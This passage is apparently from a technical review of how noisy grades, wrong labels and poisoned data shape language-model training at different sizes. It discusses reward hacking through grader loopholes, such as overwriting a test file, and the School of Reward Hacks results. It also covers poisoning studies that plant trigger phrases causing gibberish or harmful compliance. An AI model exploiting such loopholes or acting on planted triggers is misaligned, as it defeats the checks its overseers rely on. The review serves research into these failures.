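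GRPO's *clipping* also disturbs the scaling. Developers often make several updates from the same batch of responses, and clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its value when the policy produced the batch. Suppose the upper limit is 1.28 times the original probability and earlier updates have already raised it to 1.4 times. An advantage of 1 then contributes 1.28 to the training objective, while an advantage of −1 contributes −1.4. Clean and flipped grades no longer cancel, and the remainder pulls the probability back towards the permitted range. Rad and colleagues show that this hardly matters when each step is small. Plesner and colleagues add that Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so a gradient that is 20% smaller on average need not produce a step that is 20% smaller.

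### Errors that only some answers trigger

Rad and colleagues assume that the grader treats all wrong answers alike. An exploitable error violates this assumption because the grader always passes answers that use the loophole and may reject all other wrong answers.

Suppose the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and every wrong answer except those that use a particular trick, which always pass. If 1% of the policy's wrong answers use the trick, FP is 0.01 and J is 0.89. Although J is high, training will eventually favour the trick over correct answers if the policy keeps sampling the trick, because it earns an average reward of 1.0 and correct answers earn only 0.9. As the trick spreads among the wrong answers, FP rises towards 1 and J falls towards −0.1. This would happen sooner in a larger model if it were better at finding the trick. If the grader accepted every correct answer, the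 trick and the correct answers would earn the same reward, and training would not tend to remove the trick.

J measured before training can also underestimate how much a policy will learn. Egashira and colleagues trained policies with a grader that rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers and J was close to zero. One policy, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, learned to answer in Chinese. The false negative rate then fell, and accuracy improved after a delay. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates can drift as the policy changes, in which case their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

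### Prompts with inverted reward

The claim that noise changes only the speed also needs testing against persistent errors. The following derivation is this report's own. Suppose the graders for a share ε of prompts always return the opposite of the true grade, and all the other graders are always right. Over the whole training set, correct answers earn reward at the rate 1 − ε and wrong ones at the rate ε, so J is 1 − 2ε. A grader that flips each verdict at random with probability ε has the same J, which is 0.8 when ε = 0.1. But with persistent errors, J is −1 on the inverted prompts every time they come up.

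Suppose a policy has only one adjustable number, the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the same for all prompts. Clean prompts push this number up with strength 1 − ε and inverted prompts push it down with strength ε, so the net push is upward with strength 1 − 2ε. The errors slow learning, but the policy still becomes accurate on all prompts, including the inverted ones.

If the policy instead has a separate number for each prompt, each prompt follows its own version of Rad and colleagues' equation. The policy learns to answer correctly on the clean prompts and wrongly on the inverted ones, so it ends up wrong on 10% of its training prompts, although J is still 0.8 on average.

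A real network lies somewhere between these extremes. Let b be the amount by which one pass through the training set would raise the log-odds of a correct answer on every prompt if all the graders were right. Let a be the additional effect that a prompt's own grades have on that prompt alone. If all prompts start out equally difficult, the changes in the first pass are

clean prompts: b(1 − 2ε) + a

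inverted prompts: b(1 − 2ε) − a

With ε = 0.1, the policy at first improves even on the inverted prompts, provided that a is less than 0.8b.

The improvement may not last. The push from a prompt is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so it fades as the policy's answers to that prompt become reliably correct. Clean prompts improve faster, so their push fades first, while the inverted prompts keep pushing towards wrong answers. The policy starts to get worse on the inverted prompts once the push from each one exceeds the push from each clean prompt by a factor of

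b(1 − ε) / (a + bε)

With ε = 0.1, this factor is 4.5 if a is a tenth of b and 1.5 if a is half of b. In this simplified setting, the policy eventually passes that point for any a above zero. The policy's ability to treat prompts separately therefore determines when it learns the wrong behaviour, and can also determine whether it does so at all in a run of limited length.

Capacity could affect both a and b. A larger network may distinguish prompts more easily, which would increase a. It may also have learned more general methods, so that practice on one problem helps with all the others, which would increase b. The outcome depends on the ratio of the two, and the mathematics does not determine whether that ratio rises or falls with size.

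Only the shared push affects new prompts, so absorption can stay low unless the inverted prompts have a recognizable feature in common.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, derived a similar condition for wrong reference answers. In the early phase of training, correct answers can become more likely even on mislabelled prompts as long as the error share is below

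ε_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Here γ measures how strongly an update on a clean prompt helps on a mislabelled one, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and mislabelled prompts. If G_c and G_n are equal, the limit is 50% when γ is 1, 33% when γ is 0.5 and 9% when γ is 0.1. The theorem assumes that the policy initially prefers the correct answer to the wrong reference. When Qwen3-4B-Base trained with half the reference answers wrong, its accuracy at first rose similarly on clean and mislabelled problems. Later it kept rising on the clean problems but lagged on the mislabelled ones, as one would expect if updates on clean prompts came to help less on mislabelled ones.

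### Wrong answers that the policy must sample first

An inverted grader rewards every wrong answer, so the policy easily finds one, but a wrong reference answer rewards only one particular mistake. Yang and colleagues call a wrong reference *active* if the policy can produce it and *inactive* if it cannot, in which case the reference only wastes samples.

Rad and colleagues' equation has the same barrier, because p cannot change once it is exactly 0 or 1. They make this point about correct answers, but it applies equally to mistakes.

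Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the barrier depends on the number of samples. If an answer has probability π, it appears at least once in a group of G samples with probability

1 − (1 − π)^G

An answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16 samples, and one with a probability of 0.1% in about 1.6%. If training uses one group per pass, the first answer would take about 7 passes to appear on average, and the second about 63.

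Once the wrong answer appears among the sampled responses, training pushes the model strongly towards it. If it is the only one of 16 responses to earn the reward, its advantage is 3.87, and each of the other 15 gets −0.26, even if it is correct. A larger model is usually accurate enough to avoid sampling such mistakes, but not when the wrong reference comes from a slip that the model also tends to make.

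Starting probability also mattered when Egashira and colleagues planted exploitable errors. Their grader passed any response that contained a chosen short phrase, which they varied between runs. They measured how strongly each phrase was associated with correct answers by averaging the clean advantages of the responses that contained it. Phrases that were common at the start and associated with wrong answers led to collapse. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers became rarer and had little effect on training. Rare phrases associated with correct answers spread with them, and training then stalled because nearly every response passed. A loophole that is rare at the start can therefore spread if the policy tends to use it in otherwise good responses.

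### How much information the grades carry

A model needs storage capacity to memorize wrong grades, but the grades contain only a limited amount of information to store. In pretraining, every token provides information. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of storage capacity for each token of its training data. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning, a single score may cover a response hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

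*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper limit of k × H bits on the information in the rewards for k responses to a prompt, where H is the entropy of the reward, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A pass-or-fail grade carries 1 bit if half the responses pass, 0.47 bits if 90% pass and 0.08 bits if 99% pass. More accurate policies therefore receive less information per response. Grading errors reduce it further. In the example with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, a grade carries 0.40 bits about whether the answer is correct, although J is still 0.7.

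These totals are small compared with the size of a language model. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a summary of work by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, considers a run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 responses to each, which provides at most about 320,000 bits. Developers often train an adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the whole network. The smallest standard adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million responses, which provide less than 5.3 million bits. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses the same estimate of roughly 1 bit per response to advise that small adapters are enough for reinforcement learning.

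If 1,000 of 10,000 prompts have inverted rewards, a list of them takes about 4,700 bits, far less than a network with half a billion parameters can store. Storage capacity alone is therefore unlikely to explain why a large model would learn more wrong answers than a small one. A more plausible explanation is how easily training separates one prompt from another.

Very small adapters could help test whether a model learns to treat prompts with inverted rewards separately. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, or 26 bytes, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same number of parameters to imitate worked solutions raised accuracy only to 83%. They suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and had to change only its style, for instance by writing longer answers. An update of 26 bytes, or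 208 bits, cannot store a list of 1,000 inverted prompts. The model would have to treat most prompts alike, so the correct rewards, which are the majority, should determine what it learns. If a model trained this way stayed accurate on the inverted prompts while a copy with all its parameters trained did not, that would be evidence that the copy had learned to treat those prompts separately.

A tiny update might be enough to teach a model to exploit a grading error, because a single rule, such as overwriting the test file wherever possible, covers every faulty task. Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models reached 95% of the performance of full training with fewer parameters changed. They studied only mathematics, and their graders checked for exact matches with the reference answers. If the same pattern holds for loopholes, a larger model that already knows how to overwrite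 a test file would need a smaller change to start doing it regularly.

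## Fine-tuning language models of different sizes on partly wrong data

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on a smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with the response the model is meant to learn. The model can learn a wrong response without first producing it, just as an image classifier can learn a wrong label from a mislabelled photograph.

Several research teams have each fine-tuned models of different sizes on the same partly wrong data, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, larger models copied fewer of the errors, while in others they picked up undesirable behaviour more readily. The teams planted very different errors and measured different things.

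### Students trained on a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned larger models, the students, on those labels. All the models came from the GPT-4 family and shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, but their pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. Students with the same supervisor learned from the same labels, so the share of wrong labels stayed fixed while the student's size and pretraining compute rose together.

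The experiments covered three kinds of task. In the first, the student had to answer questions with two possible answers, which the team made from 22 language datasets on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. In the second, it had to find the best first move in a chess puzzle. In the third, it had to predict which of two chatbot responses a human rater preferred, as a reward model does.

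For comparison, the team also fine-tuned each student on correct labels. They report the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy after weak labels − supervisor's accuracy) / (student's accuracy after correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if the wrong labels do no harm. It rose with student size on the language tasks and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, it fell as students grew and was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It was usually around 10% on reward modelling and almost never above 20%.

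Burns and colleagues measured how often a student gave the same answer as its supervisor on test questions. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so students of every size were copying some mistakes. But larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller ones did on all three kinds of task. On the language tasks, the decline was especially strong on questions the supervisor got wrong.

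Early stopping does not explain the decline. On the language tasks, the team chose when to stop by accuracy on held-out weak labels, which should favour imitation if anything. Agreement also fell in the chess and reward-modelling runs, which had no early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. They expect that a student trained this way on unlimited data would imitate its supervisor perfectly.

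### Lower agreement can hide higher absorption

A larger student would make fewer of the supervisor's mistakes even after training on correct labels, so agreement alone does not measure absorption. PGR allows a rough estimate of how much accuracy the weak labels cost each student:

accuracy lost = (1 − PGR) × (accuracy after correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right 65% of the time, and correct labels would bring a small student to 70% accuracy and a large one to 80%. If PGR is 10% for both, the supervisor's labels bring them to 65.5% and 66.5%. The large student is slightly more accurate, but it is 13.5 percentage points below what it would reach with correct labels, compared with 4.5 for the small one.

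Larger students therefore probably lost more to the supervisor's errors on reward modelling, where PGR stayed low at every size, and on chess, where PGR fell with size. The language tasks are less clear because PGR rose with size. If the gap between the supervisor and the clean-trained student doubled from 10 points to 20 while PGR rose from 20% to 50%, the loss would still grow from 8 points to 10.

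Some of the lost accuracy may come from slower learning instead of copied mistakes, so this estimate is an upper limit on absorption in these tasks. Even so, Burns and colleagues show only that larger students make fewer of the supervisor's mistakes in total, not that they absorb less.

### Errors that are easy or hard to imitate

The supervisor's mistakes in these experiments were the ones small language models happen to make. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues replaced them with other errors but kept the share of wrong labels the same.

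The simplest version used science questions and linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of features taken from a language model. The supervisor could use only some of the features. The student could use those and more, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student was not much more accurate than the supervisor and copied many of the supervisor's mistakes. When the team instead flipped labels at random to reach the same accuracy, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

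A third version combined the two by randomly flipping some labels from a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

The team also fine-tuned language models on labels with different kinds of error. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, an easy pattern to detect, the student began fitting the errors much sooner than it did with a weak model's labels. Accuracy often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random, but with a weak model's labels it often improved at first and then declined as the student learned the weak model's mistakes.

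In the most extreme test, the researchers made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's own view. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, so the students did almost exactly as well as their supervisor.

Burns and colleagues warn that this last case may resemble the future more closely than their main experiment does. Language models learn from human writing, and future ones will probably be very good at predicting what a person would think or say. The students in the main experiment had no comparable training in predicting the answers of small models. If the wrong labels came from human raters, a larger model might learn the raters' mistakes more easily than a smaller one, and the trend with size could reverse.

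### When the supervisor and the student make the same mistakes

Later work has looked at how the relationship between the two models affects the outcome. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

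The chance term matters because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. A similarity of zero means the models agree no more than expected from their accuracies.

The team paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used. Students gained less on tasks where their initial mistakes resembled the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models. Accuracy therefore accounts for most of the raw correlation, but not all of it.

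Goel and colleagues also compared each student with a copy trained on correct labels. Average accuracy was 82.5% after training on weak labels and 86.3% after training on correct ones, a loss of 3.8 points. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the copy trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on weak labels was wrong 28.1% of the time. This is close to a direct measure of absorption, but it is somewhat too high because two training runs on the same correct labels would also differ on some questions. The students were too close in size to reveal a trend.

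In a separate analysis of 130 released models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If developers use one capable model to label training data for another, the second model may therefore already share many of the first model's errors. The labels would leave those errors uncorrected rather than introduce them. The evidence is correlational, and Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

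*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) derives another theoretical condition for a student to outperform its teacher. The teacher fits a weighted sum of inputs to noisy data, and the student fits another weighted sum to the teacher's predictions. Both pay a penalty for large weights. A student with more examples than weights and no penalty reproduces the teacher exactly, including its errors. Adding a penalty helps the student if the teacher's own penalty was too small, because it shrinks some of the distortion that noise caused in the teacher's weights. Otherwise, the student cannot do better than the teacher.

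The penalty the student needs depends on how many weights it has for each example. Suppose the label noise has a variance of 1.5, and the teacher has twice as many examples as weights and a penalty of 0.1, when the best penalty is 0.75. Their formula gives the teacher an error of 0.89, on a scale where a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. A student with twice as many examples as weights has the same error as the teacher with no penalty, and an error of 0.61 with a penalty of 1. A student with half as many examples as weights does worse than the teacher with almost no penalty, with an error of 0.94, but its error falls to 0.80 with a penalty of 1.

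A large student with little data may therefore need stronger regularization to avoid its teacher's errors. Moniri and Hassani cite related work on two-layer networks showing that training has to stop early when the student is much wider than its teacher. Results from actual language models have not matched the theory closely, however. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay and other standard regularization methods on their students and found no significant improvement.

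### Small shares of undesirable examples

The opposite result comes from research on *data poisoning*, in which someone plants bad examples in a training set. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (at most 100 examples) were undesirable. They trained every model for five passes over the data.

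The researchers tested three undesirable behaviours: complying with harmful requests, giving one-sided political commentary, and writing insecure code when the prompt mentioned a particular year. An automated evaluator scored each model's responses to new prompts. The *learned score* is the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it. To estimate the effect of size, the team fitted

learned score = family effect + share effect + β × log(number of parameters)

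The first two terms allow for differences between model families and between shares of undesirable examples. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the behaviour. These are the results after five passes:

| Behaviour | β, all families (standard error) | p-value | β, Gemma 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | −0.063 |
| One-sided political commentary | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | −0.141 |
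| Insecure code in certain prompts | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | −0.011 |

If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such regressions, a model with ten times as many parameters would score about 0.15 higher on the first behaviour, where scores run from 0 to 1. It would score about 0.09 higher on the second and about 0.06 higher on the third, where scores run from −1 to 1, though the third result is not statistically significant.

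In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger models seemed to learn less of the behaviour. Bowen and colleagues picked out this family after seeing the results, so they applied a statistical correction, because the most unusual result tends to be partly luck. With this correction, which is included in the table, the estimated probability of a reversed trend was 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for political commentary, but only 64% for insecure code. The smallest Gemma 2 model was more susceptible than other models of its size, so the reversal may come from a weakness in that model rather than unusual resistance in the larger ones. Without Gemma 2, the size effect was significant for all three behaviours after five passes.

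The team also tested whether the size effect depended on the share of undesirable examples. After five passes, they found no clear dependence for harmful requests or insecure code, but for political commentary the size effect was stronger at lower shares. After one pass, however, it was weaker at lower shares for both political commentary and harmful requests. These results give little reason to expect the size effect to vanish when errors are rarer, but the experiment covered only a fourfold range of shares.

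The estimates for harmful requests do not show smaller models catching up with larger ones as training continued. β was 0.062 after the second pass and 0.063 after the fifth. If larger models had only learned faster, smaller ones would catch up with more training. But the learning rate fell to zero over the run, which would have slowed any catching up, so a longer run could still narrow the difference.

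### What the scores measure

The learned score differs from absorption in two ways. First, it compares each model with itself before fine-tuning instead of with a copy trained on clean data. This choice of baseline matters most for harmful requests because, as Bowen and colleagues note, fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. If harmless data weakens safety training more in larger models, part of the size effect would have appeared without the bad examples.

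Second, the evaluator scored the quality of responses as well as the behaviour itself. For political commentary, it rated the bias of each response from 1 to 5 and multiplied the distance from neutral by the sum of two other ratings, for how specific and how persuasive the response was. A response with the strongest possible bias scores 1.0 if both ratings are 5, but only 0.6 if both are 3. Because a large model writes better, it could therefore score higher than a small one that is biased just as often. Quality matters for judging how much harm a model could do, but not for measuring absorption, which is about how often the behaviour occurs.

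These problems weaken the result but do not fully explain it. Better writing should raise the scores of larger models in every family, but in Gemma 2 the larger models scored lower.

### Mixed results from instruction tuning

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) had earlier counted mistakes directly in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They trained models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters to follow instructions. In the first test, they labelled negative texts that mentioned a chosen name as positive. These texts made up about 100 of some 5,000 training examples. They then gave the models new negative texts containing the name, on 13 tasks absent from training. The 3-billion model called nearly all of these texts positive, more than twice the rate of the smallest model. The 11-billion model's rate was about the same as the 3-billion model's, though there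 was almost no room for it to be higher. Larger models also needed fewer passes over the data to reach a given rate of mistakes.

In the second test, the planted examples taught the model to repeat the name as its answer to any task whose input contained it. When the name appeared, scores on new tasks fell by an average of 25.0 points for the largest model and 36.9 points for the smallest, so the largest model was more resistant in this test.

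In the first test, the models learned the rule that texts with this name are positive and applied it to new tasks. In the second, they often did not learn the intended response. Many outputs were a single character or nothing, so the drop in scores reflected a general breakdown more than a learned behaviour. A larger model could be both better at learning rules and less prone to breaking down. But Wan and colleagues tested three sizes from one family, which was not enough to establish a general trend, and Bowen and colleagues cite the lack of error bars as one reason for running their larger study.

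*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) comes closer to reward hacking by fine-tuning models on examples of gaming a grader in otherwise harmless tasks. GPT-4.1 carried this habit into new situations more than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did, which suggests that more capable models generalize it further. The experiment cannot show what happens at a fixed error share, because it did not mix the bad examples with a controlled share of clean ones. OpenAI also has not published either model's parameter count.

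### A near-constant number of bad documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share or the number of bad examples matters as models and their datasets grow together. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using compute efficiently. Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a rare trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

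With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally without it, but none learned this with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the share needed was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, while the number of documents needed was about the same.

A fixed share would therefore expose larger models to more bad documents, because they train on more data. If bad documents also made up 0.0035% of the 13-billion-parameter model's data, there would be about 5,400 of them, although 250 are already enough. An experimenter who fixes the share and lets the dataset grow with the model could find that larger models absorb more, even if size itself had no effect.

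Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger phrase was present. The training's success depended on the number of bad examples and hardly changed when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. These runs varied the amount of data but not the size of the model.

Clean data had so little effect because it did not contradict the bad examples. The trigger phrase was rare, and the clean examples did not teach the model to respond normally to it. Correct labels on similar items do counteract random wrong labels. It is therefore reasonable to expect a near-constant number of bad examples to be enough for loopholes with a recognizable sign, such as the overwritable test file, but not for scattered mistakes in reference answers. The planted behaviour can also fade, as it slowly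 did in a related experiment when the model continued training on clean text.

Souly and colleagues consider their results consistent with those of Bowen and colleagues. If additional clean data dilute the bad documents even slightly, a larger model must learn more from each bad document for the required number to stay the same. But they found little dilution in their own tests. Models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters gave similar results when trained on half or twice the usual amount of text. If there is no dilution, a constant number suggests that size has little effect on how easily a model learns this behaviour. Size could still have a modest effect, because they tested no number between 100 bad documents, which always failed, and 250, which always worked.

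### Scattered errors and coherent patterns

The results of these studies could differ because the errors follow a pattern in some and not in others. A larger pretrained model is more likely to know the right answer already, so it would better resist scattered errors, which contain no consistent rule to learn instead. When the bad examples all show the same behaviour, a larger model may recognize the pattern from fewer examples and so learn it faster.

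Burns and colleagues' tests of different types of error support part of this. Student models averaged out random label flips but quickly learned to make mistakes on long prompts, though these tests are better evidence about the type of error than about model size. Wan and colleagues' first experiment supports the other part, since the larger models learned the false rule about a name more fully.

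Other results fit less well. A weak supervisor's mistakes are not random, because they fall on the questions that small models find hard, yet larger students still agreed with those mistakes less. Evidently the pattern must be easy for the student to learn as well as coherent. The gibberish rule in the pretraining experiment was fully coherent, but larger models did not need noticeably fewer examples of it. Gemma 2 is a further exception.

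The studies also differ in how much the correct examples counteract the wrong ones. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, correct labels for the same task usually outnumbered wrong ones. Bowen and colleagues mixed the political commentary with passages from books, which did not show how to answer a political question fairly. The undesirable examples were at most 2% of the data, but they were the only examples of how to answer such questions. The larger models therefore had consistent data on political questions, which makes their faster learning less surprising.

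This makes *sample efficiency*, the tendency of larger models to learn more from each example, a serious rival explanation. If it is the full explanation, larger models should learn faster than smaller ones by the same margin whether the habit is harmful or harmless, such as ending every answer with a question. Bowen and colleagues propose a test of this kind.

They also suggest that fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models. If so, the size effect should be stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless habits. This could explain the result on harmful requests, the clearest of the three, but it fits the result on political commentary less well, since safety training mainly teaches models to refuse dangerous requests.

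Bowen and colleagues mention distillation, in which one model learns from another model's outputs, as a possible cause of the reversed trend in Gemma 2. If so, the way developers train the smaller models in a family can change the apparent effect of size, and comparisons within one family may not be fair.

An experiment could separate these explanations by fine-tuning models of several sizes from one family on a single task with 10% of the answers wrong. The wrong answers would be random in one version and follow a simple rule in the other, and both versions would include correct answers to similar questions. Copies of each size trained only on correct answers would provide the baseline. Training each size on a harmless habit, using the same number of examples, would measure how quickly it learns in general. If larger models absorbed more of the rule even after accounting for their faster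 learning of the habit, sample efficiency alone could not explain the difference.

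## Flipped preference labels and the reward models trained on them

When human preferences supply the reward, a rater's mistake reaches the policy in two steps. Raters first choose the better of two responses, and developers train a reward model on those choices. Developers then optimize the policy against the reward model's scores, without using the raters' choices again. The reward model and the policy are separate networks whose sizes developers can choose independently, so a larger network could help in one step and hurt in the other.

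Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put typical agreement between raters at 60% to 75% in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Two people can reasonably prefer different responses, so a disagreement doesn't have to mean that either label is wrong. But many choices also seem to be weakly held. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the rejected response as if the participant had chosen it, and participants noticed only 9% of the time. The swap came after the choice, so the experiment does not measure how many ordinary labels are wrong.

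### What flipping does to a fitted preference

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, called the *margin*:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

For each pair, training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability p, and an experimenter then swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share ε of pairs. The labels now favour A with probability

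(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

A true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.74 when ε is 0.2. A still scores higher than B, and this holds for any ε below one half, but the margin shrinks. The effect is larger for clear preferences than for close ones:

| True preference | Margin from clean labels | Preference after 20% flips | Margin after 20% flips | Margin remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 59% |
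| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 29% |

With 20% flips, no fitted preference can exceed 0.8, so no margin can exceed 1.39. The labels also stop fitting the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C. Before the flips, the margin between A and C is the sum of the other two, 4.39. After the flips, the first two margins are 1.05 each and add up to 2.09, but the labels for A and C imply a margin of 1.34. No three scores can match all of these margins, so the reward model can only fit them approximately, although the order stays the same.

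Smaller margins do harm mainly because the reward model also makes scoring errors of its own, which do not shrink with the margins. Without these errors, if every margin shrank by the same factor, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the change. Suppose the errors shift the margin between A and B by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then ranks the pair wrongly 1.4% of the time when the margin is 2.20, and 15% of the time when it is 1.05. More data reduce these errors. For close pairs, about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels would make up for the flips, or 2.8 times as many when ε is 0.2.

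This calculation assumes that the reward model learns the average label for similar pairs. A large reward model might instead memorize individual flipped pairs, since their labels stay wrong throughout training. It has little chance to do so if it trains on the data only once, as in several of the main experiments. Developers can also adjust the loss to account for flips, as label smoothing and robust versions of direct preference optimization do, or find mislabeled pairs and correct them.

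### Thirty per cent flipped at several sizes

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public preference datasets, starting from language models of 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They randomly flipped labels and measured pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept these percentages of their peak accuracy:

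| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

There is no clear trend with size. The 1-billion model did slightly better than the 350-million one on every dataset, but the plain 7-billion model did worst on three of the four, by a wide margin on two. Its chat version, Llama 2 Chat, has the same number of parameters but kept 13.8 points more on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. Llama 2 Chat had already trained on part of HH-RLHF, which may have protected it. The models also come from different families, and prior training seems to matter at least as much as size.

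These percentages understate the damage, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model with 70% clean accuracy that keeps 78.9% of it falls to 55%, leaving only about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The measure also favours weak models. If flips reduce a reward model to guessing, it keeps 91% of its clean accuracy if that was 55%, but only 67% if it was 75%. Part of the larger loss at 7 billion parameters could therefore reflect a higher clean accuracy.

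Shen and colleagues concluded that accuracy holds up until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. They attributed this to random flips making the reward models less confident instead of teaching them to prefer worse responses. As they flipped more labels, the predicted preferences moved towards 0.5, as the calculation above would suggest, and this happened at every model size.

### Why accuracy can hide the damage

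Pairwise accuracy measures only which response scores higher, so a margin of 0.1 counts as much as a margin of 5. Wu measured both accuracy and margin on HH-RLHF, using 160,800 training pairs and flip rates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. One reward model was built on DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters, and the other on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion.

Flipping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. But its rankings differed from the clean model's on 11% of test pairs with 10% of labels flipped, and on 20% of test pairs with 30% flipped. Two clean training runs would also disagree on some pairs, so the flips may not account for all of these changes. The average margin fell much faster than accuracy. Wu fitted a curve to the margins and estimated that they halve when 16.3% of labels are flipped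 for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

This result is consistent with larger reward models resisting label errors better, but the two models differ in architecture, pretraining and learning rate as well as size. DeBERTa is an encoder, which processes the whole text at once, and Gemma is a decoder, which processes it from left to right. The estimate for Gemma falls between the measured rates of 30% and 50%, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

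It is also higher than the Bradley–Terry calculation allows. If the reward model fits the label probabilities exactly, flipping 25% of the labels should halve even the smallest margins. Gemma's margins must have been too small after one pass over the clean labels or too large after one pass over the flipped ones. If they were too large, part of the apparent robustness would be overconfidence.

Wu found that reward correlated more strongly with response length as the labels got worse. The correlation was 0.16 for the clean model and 0.29 with 30% flips. With 50% flips, the labels contained no information about quality, but the reward model still tended to rank longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Random flips do not favour long responses, so this tendency must come from the model or the training method. A policy could therefore learn to write longer answers even when the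 label errors are random.

The damage also depended heavily on which pairs Wu flipped. Flipping the 30% with the smallest margins removed nearly all of both models' signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Raters are probably more likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so tests with uniformly random flips may underestimate the harm from real mistakes. But reversing every close pair is an extreme case, since confused raters would still get about half of them right.

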